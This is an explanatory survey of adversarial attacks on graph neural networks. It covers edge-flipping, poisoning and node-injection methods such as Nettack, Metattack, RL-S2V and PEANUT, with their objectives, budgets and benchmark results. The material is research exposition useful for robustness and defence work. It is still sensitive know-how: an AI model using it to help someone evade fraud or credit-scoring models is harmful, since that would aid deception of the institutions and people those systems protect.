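# Adversarial attacks on graph learning: node classification, link prediction, community detection, network embedding and graph matching

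## What does an attacker change in a graph, and what counts as damage?

An adversarial attack on graph learning is a small, deliberate change to a network that makes a program learning from it give worse answers. The network can be any record of what connects to what, such as friendships, citations, payments or computers that contact servers. Programs that learn from such records recommend friends, score borrowers and detect fraud. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use them, from drug discovery to power grids. Research on attacking these programs is recent. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) examined how people could rearrange their friendships to escape network analysis. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) describe their paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks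 for Graph Data*, as the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry attributes.

### Graphs and the four tasks

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which share an edge. Take five people on a social network. Ana, Ben and Cara are all friends with one another, Cara is also friends with Dev, and Dev with Eli. The adjacency matrix $A$ holds a 1 for each pair of friends and a 0 for every other pair, with rows and columns in alphabetical order:

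$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0&0\\1&1&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0&1\\0&0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Friendship is mutual, so each edge fills two cells. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so Cara has degree 3 and Eli has degree 1. Many datasets also include a second table, the feature matrix $X$, with a row for each node and a column for each attribute, such as whether a person's posts contain a given word.

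Four tasks work on a single graph of this kind.

| Task | Input | Output | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | The graph, its features and the classes of a few nodes | A class for every other node | Accuracy, or the misclassification rate |
| Link prediction | The graph with some edges missing | A score for each unjoined pair | AUC, average precision |
| Community detection | The edges | A division of the nodes into groups | Modularity, normalised mutual information |
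| Network embedding | The edges, sometimes the features | A vector for each node | The score of a later task that uses the vectors |

*A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists AUC, average precision and normalised mutual information among the commonly used scores. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real link scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with no link, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is high when the real links are ranked near the top. Normalised mutual information measures how well the detected groups agree with communities known in advance.

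Modularity needs no known answer. It is the share of edges that fall inside communities minus the share that chance would put there:

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{e_c}{m}-\left(\frac{k_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $e_c$ the number inside community $c$, and $k_c$ the sum of the degrees of its members. If Ana, Ben and Cara form one community and Dev and Eli the other, four of the five edges lie inside communities. The fraction expected by chance is 0.58, so $Q$ is 0.8 − 0.58 = 0.22. If Ben then befriends Eli, the new edge halves $Q$ for the same division to 0.11.

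An embedding has no score of its own, so researchers measure damage to it through a task that uses it. When Zügner and colleagues tested their attack on DeepWalk, which learns vectors from random walks through the graph, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors and counted its mistakes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) likewise describes the aim of such attacks as harming later node classification or link prediction. Another task, graph matching, looks for the node in one network that represents the same person or thing as a given node in another.

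### How one edge reaches distant nodes

A graph neural network computes each node's output by repeatedly mixing the node's features with those of its neighbours. Many attacks aim at the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Each of its layers applies the rule

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

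The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, containing the node's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}$ is $X$. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with 1s added on the diagonal, so that each node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $\tilde A$, which are the node degrees plus one. The two factors $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ give an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$, which keeps well-connected nodes from dominating. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights adjusted in training, which are the same for every node, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the last layer, a function that produces class probabilities replaces $\sigma$.

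Each layer mixes the features of direct neighbours, so two layers reach nodes two steps away. Eli starts three steps from Ana, so Eli's features don't affect Ana's predicted class in a two-layer network. When Ben befriends Eli, this creates a path from Ana through Ben to Eli, although Ana's own friendships haven't changed. If we leave out the nonlinear function, Eli's features enter Ana's result with weight $\frac{1}{\sqrt{12}}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{12}}=\frac{1}{12}$. Ben's own features also count for less in Ana's result, because the increase in Ben's degree lowers the weight of the edge between them from 0.33 to 0.29.

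In an influencer attack, as Zügner and colleagues call it, the attacker manipulates only nodes other than the target. A direct attack manipulates the target itself and needs fewer changes, but influencer attacks are still realistic. In their example, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the classification of another account that the fraudster does not control.

The mixing helps accuracy because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class. An attacker who connects nodes of different classes weakens this tendency, so the mixing can reduce accuracy instead.

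### The attacker's choices

Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give a general form that covers most attacks on node classification. With the sign turned round so that the attacker maximises error, it reads

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\ \sum_{v\in T}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)_v,\,y_v\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

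The attacker searches the set $\Phi(G)$ of permitted graphs for the altered graph $\hat G$ on which the model $f$ makes the largest error $\ell$ over the nodes in $T$, whose true classes are $y_v$. Training chooses the model parameters $\theta^*$ that best fit the graph $G'$.

If $G'$ is the clean graph, this is an evasion attack, which changes the input of a finished model. If $G'$ is the altered graph, it is a poisoning attack, and the model learns from spoiled data. If $T$ contains a few chosen nodes the attack is targeted; if it contains all the test nodes it is global. (In work on images "targeted" usually means something else, namely forcing one particular wrong answer.)

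The permitted changes depend on what the attacker can access. Most attacks add or delete edges, while others change features, such as the words in a profile. Adding edges tends to be easier than deleting them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a shopper who can buy more items but cannot erase old purchase records. In node injection, the attacker leaves existing edges alone and adds new nodes, such as fake accounts, with edges of their own. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that this is appealing because modifying the existing graph requires permission and, in security-sensitive systems, can easily set off alarms.

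A budget $\Delta$ caps the total. In the version of Zügner and colleagues, each flipped edge and each flipped binary feature costs one:

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|+\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|\le\Delta$$

Researchers set the budget $\Delta$ differently. Zügner and colleagues set it to the target node's degree plus two. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) allows a fixed share of the edges that touch the nodes under attack, and can add a local rule, for instance that no node's degree may grow by more than half. Even a small share can mean many changes, since 5% of the 5,429 citation links in Cora, a standard test graph of 2,708 scientific papers, is 271 flips. The budget also fixes the scope of a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within that budget can change a given output.

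Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute how the output responds to any change. In a grey-box attack, the attacker typically has the training data and labels but no access to the model, so they train a surrogate, plan the attack on it, and rely on the damage carrying over to the real model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model and can at most send queries and observe the outputs. Knowledge of the data is a separate assumption. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) assume an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier but, in their main setting, sees the entire graph, every feature and every training label. Chen and colleagues call such complete knowledge of the data impractical,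 but say it is the most common assumption in the field.

### Why poisoning comes naturally

In the standard graph experiment, a model trains on the same graph it is tested on, whereas an image classifier is tested on new photographs. A model for Cora, for example, trains on the whole graph, including the words and citations of the test papers, with only the topics of those papers hidden. This is called transductive learning. An attacker who adds a citation to a test paper therefore also changes the training data. Zügner and colleagues conclude that evasion attacks, which assume the model's parameters stay fixed, are unrealistic in this setting because the operator would retrain the model on the manipulated graph.

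*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adds the logical objection that a defender who saw the clean graph during training could store it and restore it whenever an altered one arrives. This defence is perfect and loses no accuracy, but it shows nothing about the model. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore test evasion only in the inductive setting, where the training graph excludes the test nodes.

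Sources disagree about whether poisoning or evasion does more harm. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) calls poisoning more damaging, while Chen and colleagues write that it mostly works badly because retraining reduces its effect. The best evidence comes from *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 453,000 experiments under one protocol. With a single change per target, Nettack (the attack that Zügner and colleagues built) made a graph convolutional network misclassify 29.6% of targets on Cora by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. On Citeseer, another citation graph, it was 28.1% and 36.4%. Another attack, PR-BCD, did about equally well both ways on Citeseer. So retraining did not remove the damage. Some of the gap between poisoning and evasion may be noise, though, because all the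 targets were nodes that the first model classified correctly, some of them barely, and a second training run could get a few of those wrong even without an attack.

### Measuring the damage

The obvious measure of damage from a global attack is the rise in the misclassification rate. A classifier that ignores the edges is a good baseline for comparison. Zügner and Günnemann reduced the accuracy of graph convolutional networks below such a baseline, which means the operator would get better results without using the graph.

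Researchers measure damage to a single target by the classification margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any wrong class. If the true class scores 0.6 and the highest-scoring wrong class scores 0.3, the margin is 0.3. The attack has succeeded if the margin is below zero.

The measured damage depends heavily on which target nodes the experimenter picks. Zügner and colleagues took 40 correctly classified nodes per run: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random. Many later papers used the same selection method. Ngo and colleagues object that it can leave out high-degree nodes, which resist attack better because a few false neighbours have less influence among many real ones. Their set of 50 includes the ten correctly classified nodes of highest degree and the ten of lowest degree. They found that the choice of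 targets, together with the way the attacked model was trained, could distort the results completely.

### Why gradients only guide the search

Someone attacking an image uses the gradient to nudge every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error. In a graph, each entry of the adjacency matrix $A$ is 0 or 1, so an attacker can only add or remove a whole edge, such as a friendship.

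Trying every combination of flips is infeasible. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so there are roughly $5\times10^{30}$ ways to choose five flips. The common workaround is to treat entries as if they could take any value between 0 and 1, compute the gradient, and flip the entry that looks most promising. But the gradient only describes the effect of a tiny step away from 0, and the error may change at a different rate on the way to 1. Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the true effect of flips and found cases where even the sign was wrong. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also show that two flips that each lower the error can raise it when made together.

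Attack designers have worked around this problem in different ways. Nettack uses a surrogate model simple enough to calculate the exact effect of each candidate flip. Zügner and Günnemann still use the gradient but make one flip at a time. Akhondzadeh and colleagues replace gradients with an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the lists of flips that reduce accuracy most. On average, this cut accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. A model may therefore withstand a gradient attack only because the attack searched poorly for damaging flips.

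### What "unnoticeable" can mean

A person can compare two photographs by eye, but nobody can look at a graph with thousands of nodes and see that five edges, or even five hundred, are new. Researchers therefore use substitutes for visual inspection, most commonly a small budget that limits how many changes the attacker can make.

Zügner and colleagues added a test on the degree distribution, which is how many nodes have each degree. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, with many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree. They fit one power law to the original and altered degrees pooled together, then one to each separately. The altered graph passes if the separate fits explain the data hardly any better than the pooled fit. The threshold is so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time. When features are words, they allow a new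 word only if it often occurs alongside words the node already has. Without that rule, their attack added "david" to papers on neural networks. Zügner and Günnemann keep the degree test and also forbid leaving any node without edges.

These substitutes constrain an attacker less than they appear to. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of random pairs of edges rewires a graph completely without changing its degree distribution. Small budgets can also allow large changes. Most nodes in real graphs have few edges, so a handful of flips can replace a node's entire neighbourhood, and a budget of the node's degree plus two is always enough to cut all its edges. The node's true class may then have changed, so a model that changes its answer may be right. On synthetic graphs, where they could calculate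 the most likely class, Gosch and colleagues found that for most nodes, a large share of the changes allowed by the usual budgets alter the correct answer.

### Who the attacker is

The standard examples of attacks are criminal. Jin and colleagues describe fraudsters who fake connections to customers with high credit scores. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, describe a borrower who fools a credit model by adding a friendship. But Waniek and colleagues intended their methods for members of the public who want privacy and activist groups under oppressive governments, as well as for security agencies that need to know how terrorists might hide. *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (2023) also acknowledges that its algorithm could shield a journalist or a criminal network.

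The mathematics is the same whatever the motive, because the formula above includes only a set of permitted changes, a model and an error to maximise. In practice, the cases usually differ in which changes are permitted, since a private person can edit little beyond their own friendships. "Attacker" is a technical word for anyone who changes the graph to spoil the result, so a defence that exposes a fraudster can also expose an activist.

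## How can a few edges change the class a model gives to a node?

Consider a model much simpler than a graph neural network. Every node has a score, and the model averages a node's score with the scores of its neighbours. A positive average puts the node in one class and a negative average puts it in the other. Now take a node that scores +1 and has $d$ neighbours that also score +1. An attacker connects it to $k$ nodes that score −1, and the average becomes

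$$\frac{1+d-k}{1+d+k}$$

The average for a node with $d$ neighbours is zero after $k=d+1$ new edges. It becomes negative when $k$ reaches $d+2$, and the node changes class. A node with two neighbours therefore changes class after 4 new edges. A node with ten neighbours needs 12, and its average is still 0.47 after 4.

Deleting edges is weaker here than adding them. Like an addition, each deletion lowers the numerator by one, but deleting all $d$ edges still leaves the node's own +1, so its class stays the same.

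In real graphs, a node's neighbours rarely all have the same score, which helps the attacker. If seven of ten neighbours score +1 and three score −1, the total starts at 5 instead of 11, and 6 new edges are enough to change the class. An attacker needs more edges when the homophily around a node is stronger, but a node with few neighbours has little protection even when they all have the same score.

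### Which edges do the damage

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves this intuition for a two-layer network without nonlinear functions. The proofs assume an idealised graph where each node's features are a noisy copy of its class and all nodes near the target have the same degree. If the graph is homophilous, a single change raises the attacker's loss only when it connects two nodes of different classes or disconnects two of the same class. Changing the target's own edges raises the loss more than changing edges further away.

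In heterophilous networks, such as networks of romantic relationships, edges mostly join nodes of different classes. The most harmful edge to add then depends on the degrees of the two nodes it joins. If either the target or its new neighbour has a low degree, a different-class edge is still the most harmful. If both degrees are high and homophily is low enough, a same-class edge is the most harmful. For example, with seven classes and a target of degree 10, the formula in the theorem requires the new neighbour to have a degree of at least 15.

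The theorem for homophilous graphs shows that effective attacks reduce homophily, but Zhu and colleagues point out that many changes that reduce homophily do little harm. An attacker still has to find the right edges, and most research on these attacks has been about better ways to search for them.

### Nettack: one target, exact scores

Zügner and colleagues built Nettack in 2018 to attack one node at a time. They begin with a surrogate model, a two-layer graph convolutional network without the usual nonlinear function between its layers, so its two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$. Apart from a final step that turns scores into probabilities, the surrogate is $\hat A^2XW$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix $\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$. This is close to the averaging model above. $XW$ gives each node a score for each class, and the target's row of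 $\hat A^2$ contains the weights for combining the scores of all nodes within two steps of it.

The attacker trains $W$ once on the clean graph and then keeps it fixed. The attack tries to maximise

$$\mathcal L_s=\max_{c\ne c_{\text{old}}}\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c}-\big[\hat A^2XW\big]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}$$

where $v_0$ is the target and $c_{\text{old}}$ its original class. This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, measured in the surrogate's raw scores, so a value above zero means the surrogate now gets the target wrong.

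Nettack then repeats a short loop:

1. List every edge flip and feature change that the rules permit.
2. Calculate $\mathcal L_s$ after each one.
3. Make the change with the highest result, and start again from the altered graph until the budget runs out.

Step 2 avoids recomputing $\hat A^2$ for every candidate, which would be slow. One flip alters only a few entries in the target's row, and a formula updates each entry in constant time. Feature changes are even easier to evaluate because, for a fixed rival class, the loss is linear in $X$, so the gradient gives the exact effect of changing a word.

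The two tests described earlier decide which changes are permissible. In the degree test, $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under its best-fitting power law, and the attacker needs

$$2\big[\ell(\text{original})+\ell(\text{altered})-\ell(\text{pooled})\big]<0.004$$

For the word test, pick one of a paper's existing words at random, then pick at random one of the words that appear alongside it anywhere in the dataset. The probability of landing on word $i$ is

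$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have appeared with $j$. The attacker may add word $i$ if this probability exceeds half the largest value it could take. Very common words appear with almost everything, so they have a large $d_j$ and lend little support to a new word. Deleting words is always allowed. Under this rule, the words Nettack changed most often in papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian". These would fit naturally in such a paper, but they also suggest another of the dataset's topics, probabilistic models.

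Nettack needed about three changes on average to make the surrogate model misclassify a paper in Cora-ML, a version of the Cora citation graph. Changing edges had more effect than changing features, and changing both worked best.

The main experiment was harder because it retrained an ordinary graph convolutional network on each altered graph. It used the largest connected part of three networks: Cora-ML (2,810 papers and 7,981 links), Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,757 links) and PolBlogs, a network of political blogs (1,222 blogs and 16,714 links). The surrogate had labels for 20% of the nodes. The budget was the target's degree plus two, which is also the number of edges needed in the averaging model. The table gives the percentage of targets that the retrained model still classified correctly.

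| Graph | No attack | Nettack, direct | Nettack, through neighbours | Gradient method | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90 | 1 | 67 | 3 | 61 |
| Citeseer | 88 | 2 | 62 | 7 | 60 |
| PolBlogs | 93 | 6 | 86 | 41 | 36 |

The gradient method adapts a standard attack on image classifiers to flip whole edges. It nearly matched Nettack on the citation graphs but did much worse on PolBlogs. In the random attack, every new edge connects the target to a node of another class. On Cora-ML, the model still classified 61% of targets correctly after this attack, even though the budget would be enough to change their class in the averaging model. This is likely because Cora-ML has seven classes, so random neighbours split their influence among six wrong classes, while Nettack can concentrate on one. Random edges caused far more misclassifications on PolBlogs, which has only two classes.

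In the influencer attack, Nettack could change only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target, not the target itself. The model still classified most targets correctly, but the attack reduced the share of correctly classified targets by 23 percentage points on Cora-ML.

Nettack worked on nodes of every degree. After the attack, the model correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with 100 or more. But the budget grows with degree, so the attacker could make at least 102 changes for each node in the second group. These success rates therefore don't show that high-degree nodes take many more changes to attack.

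Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with only the part of Cora-ML nearest the target. They planned the attack on that part, then made the same changes in the full graph. Direct attacks still did significant damage when this part was only 10% of the graph, although they needed more changes. Influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph.

### Learning to attack from answers alone

In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) worked in parallel on an attacker who cannot look inside the model, but can submit altered graphs and see only the predicted class. Jin and colleagues describe their method, RL-S2V, as the first to use reinforcement learning to attack graph data in a black-box setting.

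For a target node $c$ with true class $y$, the objective is

$$\max_{\tilde G}\ \mathbb 1\big[f(\tilde G,c)\ne y\big]$$

where the altered graph $\tilde G$ may differ from the original in at most $m$ edges, all close to the target. The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, so it has no slope to follow. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a game of $m$ moves. The state is the graph as altered so far, a move adds or deletes an edge, and the reward comes only at the end: +1 if the model gets the target wrong and −1 if it doesn't.

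The attacker learns a function $Q$ that estimates the final reward for each move, assuming the best play afterwards. The estimates should satisfy

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\max_{a'}Q^*(s_{t+1},a')$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the move and $r$ the immediate reward, which is zero until the last move. Scoring every pair of nodes would be too slow, so the attacker chooses one end of the edge first and then the other. In Cora this replaces one choice among 3.7 million pairs with two choices among 2,708 nodes. $Q$ is itself a graph neural network, and all targets share it, so what the attacker learns on some nodes can carry over to others.

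The node experiments deliberately limited the attacker to deleting a single edge within two steps of the target. Three of the four graphs were citation networks. The fourth, Finance, contained one day of transactions on an e-commerce site, with 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards as nodes. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a graph convolutional network that was not retrained after the attack.

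| Graph | No attack | Random deletion | RL-S2V | Best possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 67.6 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Cora | 81.0 | 78.5 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| Pubmed | 79.9 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| Finance | 88.7 | 87.4 | 85.4 | 85.2 |

The last column shows the result of trying every permitted deletion. RL-S2V came within one percentage point of that result on all four graphs and did about as well as a white-box method that used the model's gradients, so hiding the gradients gave almost no protection here. On Cora, the attacker also reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0% on a separate set of nodes that it had never queried.

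The absolute damage is modest because the permitted change is small. In the averaging model, a deletion can matter only for a node whose neighbours already disagree, and about a tenth of the test nodes in the citation graphs seem to have been that close to the boundary. Dai and colleagues report that two changes reduce accuracy to 60% or lower, but they kept the limit at one because many nodes have so few edges that losing two might change the node's true class. Later methods were not limited to deleting edges. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes a successor called ReWatt, whose developers attribute its better results partly to a better balance between adding and removing edges.

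### Metattack: spoiling the training

Nettack trains its surrogate on the clean graph and does not account for how each flip would change the training. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann addressed this with an attack now usually called Metattack, designed to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It uses the poisoning version of the general formula given earlier, which has two levels. At the inner level, the operator trains the best model they can on the altered graph. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the graph that minimises a loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$, so that even this model does badly.

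Ideally $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ would be the negative of the model's error on the test nodes, but the attacker doesn't know their classes. The attacker can instead maximise the error on the training nodes, or predict the missing classes with a surrogate model and maximise the error against those predictions. The second method, called Meta-Self, had the better average rank when the attacker could change 1% and 5% of the edges.

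To solve the two levels together, the attacker differentiates through the training. Training is a sequence of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A)\big)$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size. Each step uses the adjacency matrix $A$, so the final weights $\theta_T$ also depend on $A$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_A\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial f}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_T}\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial A}\right]$$

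The first term in the brackets is the effect of an edge on the predictions when the weights stay fixed. The second is its effect on the weights, which the attacker finds by working back through all 100 training steps. Zügner and Günnemann call the result a meta-gradient, a term from research on tuning the settings of a learning algorithm, and they treat the graph as one of those settings.

The attacker flips the permitted edge with the most promising meta-gradient, retrains the surrogate from a new random start, and repeats. For an existing edge, the attacker reverses the sign of the meta-gradient, because the edge can only be removed. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML takes 399 flips and as many training runs, which is one reason this method is hard to use on larger graphs.

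The table shows the percentage of nodes that a graph convolutional network misclassified after training on the altered graph. The last column is for DICE, a baseline from Waniek and colleagues that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them.

| Graph | No attack | Meta-Self, 1% of edges | Meta-Self, 5% | Meta-Self, 10% | DICE, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 19.5 |
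| Citeseer | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 29.7 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 14.4 |

Changing 1% of the edges in the citation graphs barely changed the model's error rate. Changing 5% raised the error rate on Cora-ML by almost half. An attack that changed as many edges but ignored their effect on training raised it only from 16.6% to 17.2%, so most of the increase came from accounting for that effect.

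In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann tested separately how altered edges affect training and prediction. They changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. A model trained on the clean graph had 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the altered one. A model trained on the altered graph was right only about half the time, even when it was given the clean graph for prediction. The altered edges harmed the model mainly during training, so restoring the graph later would not repair it without retraining.

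Homophily explains only part of this. In Cora-ML, 71% of Meta-Self's changes connected nodes of different classes, and another 15% removed edges between nodes of the same class. DICE makes only these two kinds of change and has access to the true class of every node, yet it was far weaker. Compared with ordinary edges, the inserted ones were slightly more likely to connect distant nodes of low degree, but there was no clear pattern. The paper does not explain why these edges are so destructive.

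Partial knowledge weakened Metattack more than it weakened Nettack's direct attacks. When the attacker saw 30% of the nodes and made 10% changes, errors on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% under full knowledge. Errors on Citeseer rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%. This makes sense because Metattack targets the whole training process, which depends on labelled nodes spread across the graph.

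### Choosing all the flips together

Nettack and Metattack never reconsider a flip once they have made it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adjusted all the possible flips at the same time. Let $s$ be a list with one entry for each pair of nodes, where 1 means "flip this pair" and 0 means "leave it alone". They allow each entry to take any value in between and solve

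$$\min_{s}\ \sum_i f_i(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j s_j\le\varepsilon,\quad s_j\in[0,1]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget. One choice for $f_i$ is the classification margin of node $i$ with a floor:

$$f_i=\max\Big\{Z_{i,y_i}-\max_{c\ne y_i}Z_{i,c},\,-\kappa\Big\}$$

$Z_{i,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for node $i$, and $y_i$ is the node's true class. Because of the floor $-\kappa$, the attacker gains nothing by making the model more wrong about a node once it is wrong by $\kappa$, so the remaining changes can go to other nodes.

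The attack uses projected gradient descent. Each round takes a small step that lowers the objective, then brings the result back within the budget by subtracting the same amount from every entry and clipping the values to between 0 and 1. In an example with a budget of 2, four entries have risen to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 3. Subtracting 0.25 from each gives 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, which add up to 2.

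After 200 rounds, the attacker has to turn these fractions into whole edges. They treat each fraction as the probability of flipping the edge between that pair of nodes, draw 20 random sets of flips, and keep the most damaging set that fits the budget.

By changing 5% of the edges, this relaxed solver raised the misclassification rate of a fixed graph convolutional network from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 37.1% on Citeseer. These results use the better of two loss functions for each graph. A greedy gradient attack reached 25.2% on Cora and 34.6% on Citeseer. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also describes relaxed solvers as much better than the greedy method.

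The advantage was less clear when the model could be retrained, a case in which Xu and colleagues alternate between improving the attack and retraining the weights. Their attack reached 30.8% on Cora and 39.6% on Citeseer, compared with 29.6% and 39.7% for Meta-Self. They warn that this comparison is not quite fair, because the retrained weights may be poor for reasons unrelated to the attack. Unlike RL-S2V, the method also assumes that the attacker can compute the model's gradients.

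Many later papers build on these four attacks, including those that try to run them on larger graphs or defend against them. All four assume the attacker can edit connections between existing nodes. Many real attackers can't do that, but they can open new accounts.

### Attacks that only add nodes

Node injection suits such attackers. If $A_a$ records the edges between the new nodes and the old ones, and $X_a$ contains the new nodes' features, the attacked graph is

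$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A&A_a^{\top}\\A_a&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{pmatrix}X\\X_a\end{pmatrix}$$

The zero means the new nodes are not connected to one another. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) gives the usual limits on the number of new nodes and the degree of each. The objective is still to make the model misclassify chosen nodes.

An injected node has a great advantage over an existing one because the attacker chooses its features. In the averaging model, a fake neighbour could score −12 instead of −1, so a single edge to it would change the class of a node with ten neighbours. Researchers therefore often limit the features, for example by capping how many can be active.

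Adding a single node to the graph can be enough to change the class a model gives to another node. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) introduces TIRBA, which adds one node and one edge for each target. The attacker queries the model for its scores, finds the second most likely class, and moves the new node's features towards that class's average, because this is probably the shortest way across the decision boundary. The learning algorithm is rewarded for increasing the model's error relative to its original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true class. On Pubmed, a citation graph with three classes, the misclassification rate approached 94%.

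TIRBA still has to train its attack policy through repeated queries. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) also queries the model directly instead of building a surrogate, but it attacks graph neural networks that use language models to process text. It did better than 12 other methods, although it assumes the attacker controls both the text and the connections of the new nodes.

### PEANUT: one query and no search

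*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) uses no gradients, surrogate models or repeated queries. The attacker queries the model once for its output on every node, then calculates the edges of the injected nodes directly. The injected nodes can have all-zero features.

It may seem odd that a blank node could do any harm. In a two-layer network, however, it can pass information along. In the first layer it collects features from the nodes connected to it, and in the second it sends the mixture back to them. Kohli and Sikdar show this for a linear network that computes $Z=S^2X\Theta$, where $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $\Theta$ the weights. If $S_v$ contains the connections between real and injected nodes, and the attacker can write these directly into the normalised matrix, the output for the real nodes changes by

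$$Z_p-Z=S_vS_v^{\top}X\Theta$$

They then look for the $S_v$ that makes this change as large as possible when the squares of its entries may add up to no more than $\Delta^2$. The solution is

$$S_v^*=\Delta\,u_1v^{\top}$$

where $v$ is any vector of length 1, and $u_1$ is the dominant eigenvector of $HH^{\top}$, with $H=X\Theta$. This matrix records how alike the scores of each pair of nodes are before any mixing, and $u_1$ gives the most weight to the nodes that share the strongest common pattern. Each real node receives connections in proportion to its entry in $u_1$.

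An outside attacker doesn't know $H$, so they use the model's output $Z$ instead. Using $Z$ no longer guarantees the largest change, but in tests on three citation graphs it produced changes of comparable size. The attacker also drops negative connections, which a simple filter would remove anyway.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the linear network lost, without being retrained, when the attacker added 1%, 5% or 10% more nodes. Here the attacker changed the ordinary adjacency matrix, which the model then normalised. The last column shows the loss when the injected nodes were connected at random.

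| Graph | Accuracy before attack (%) | Loss at 1% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Random connections, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.9 | 0.7 | 41.6 | 58.7 | 33.3 |
| Citeseer | 73.4 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 30.3 | 6.4 |
| Pubmed | 83.0 | 6.3 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |

At 5%, the best of four established injection attacks lowered accuracy by less than PEANUT on Cora (28.3 points) and Pubmed (20.1), and by slightly more on Citeseer (10.3). Random connections also beat all four attacks on Cora and Pubmed, so much of PEANUT's strength must come from what it allows the attacker to do, and only a smaller part from the eigenvector.

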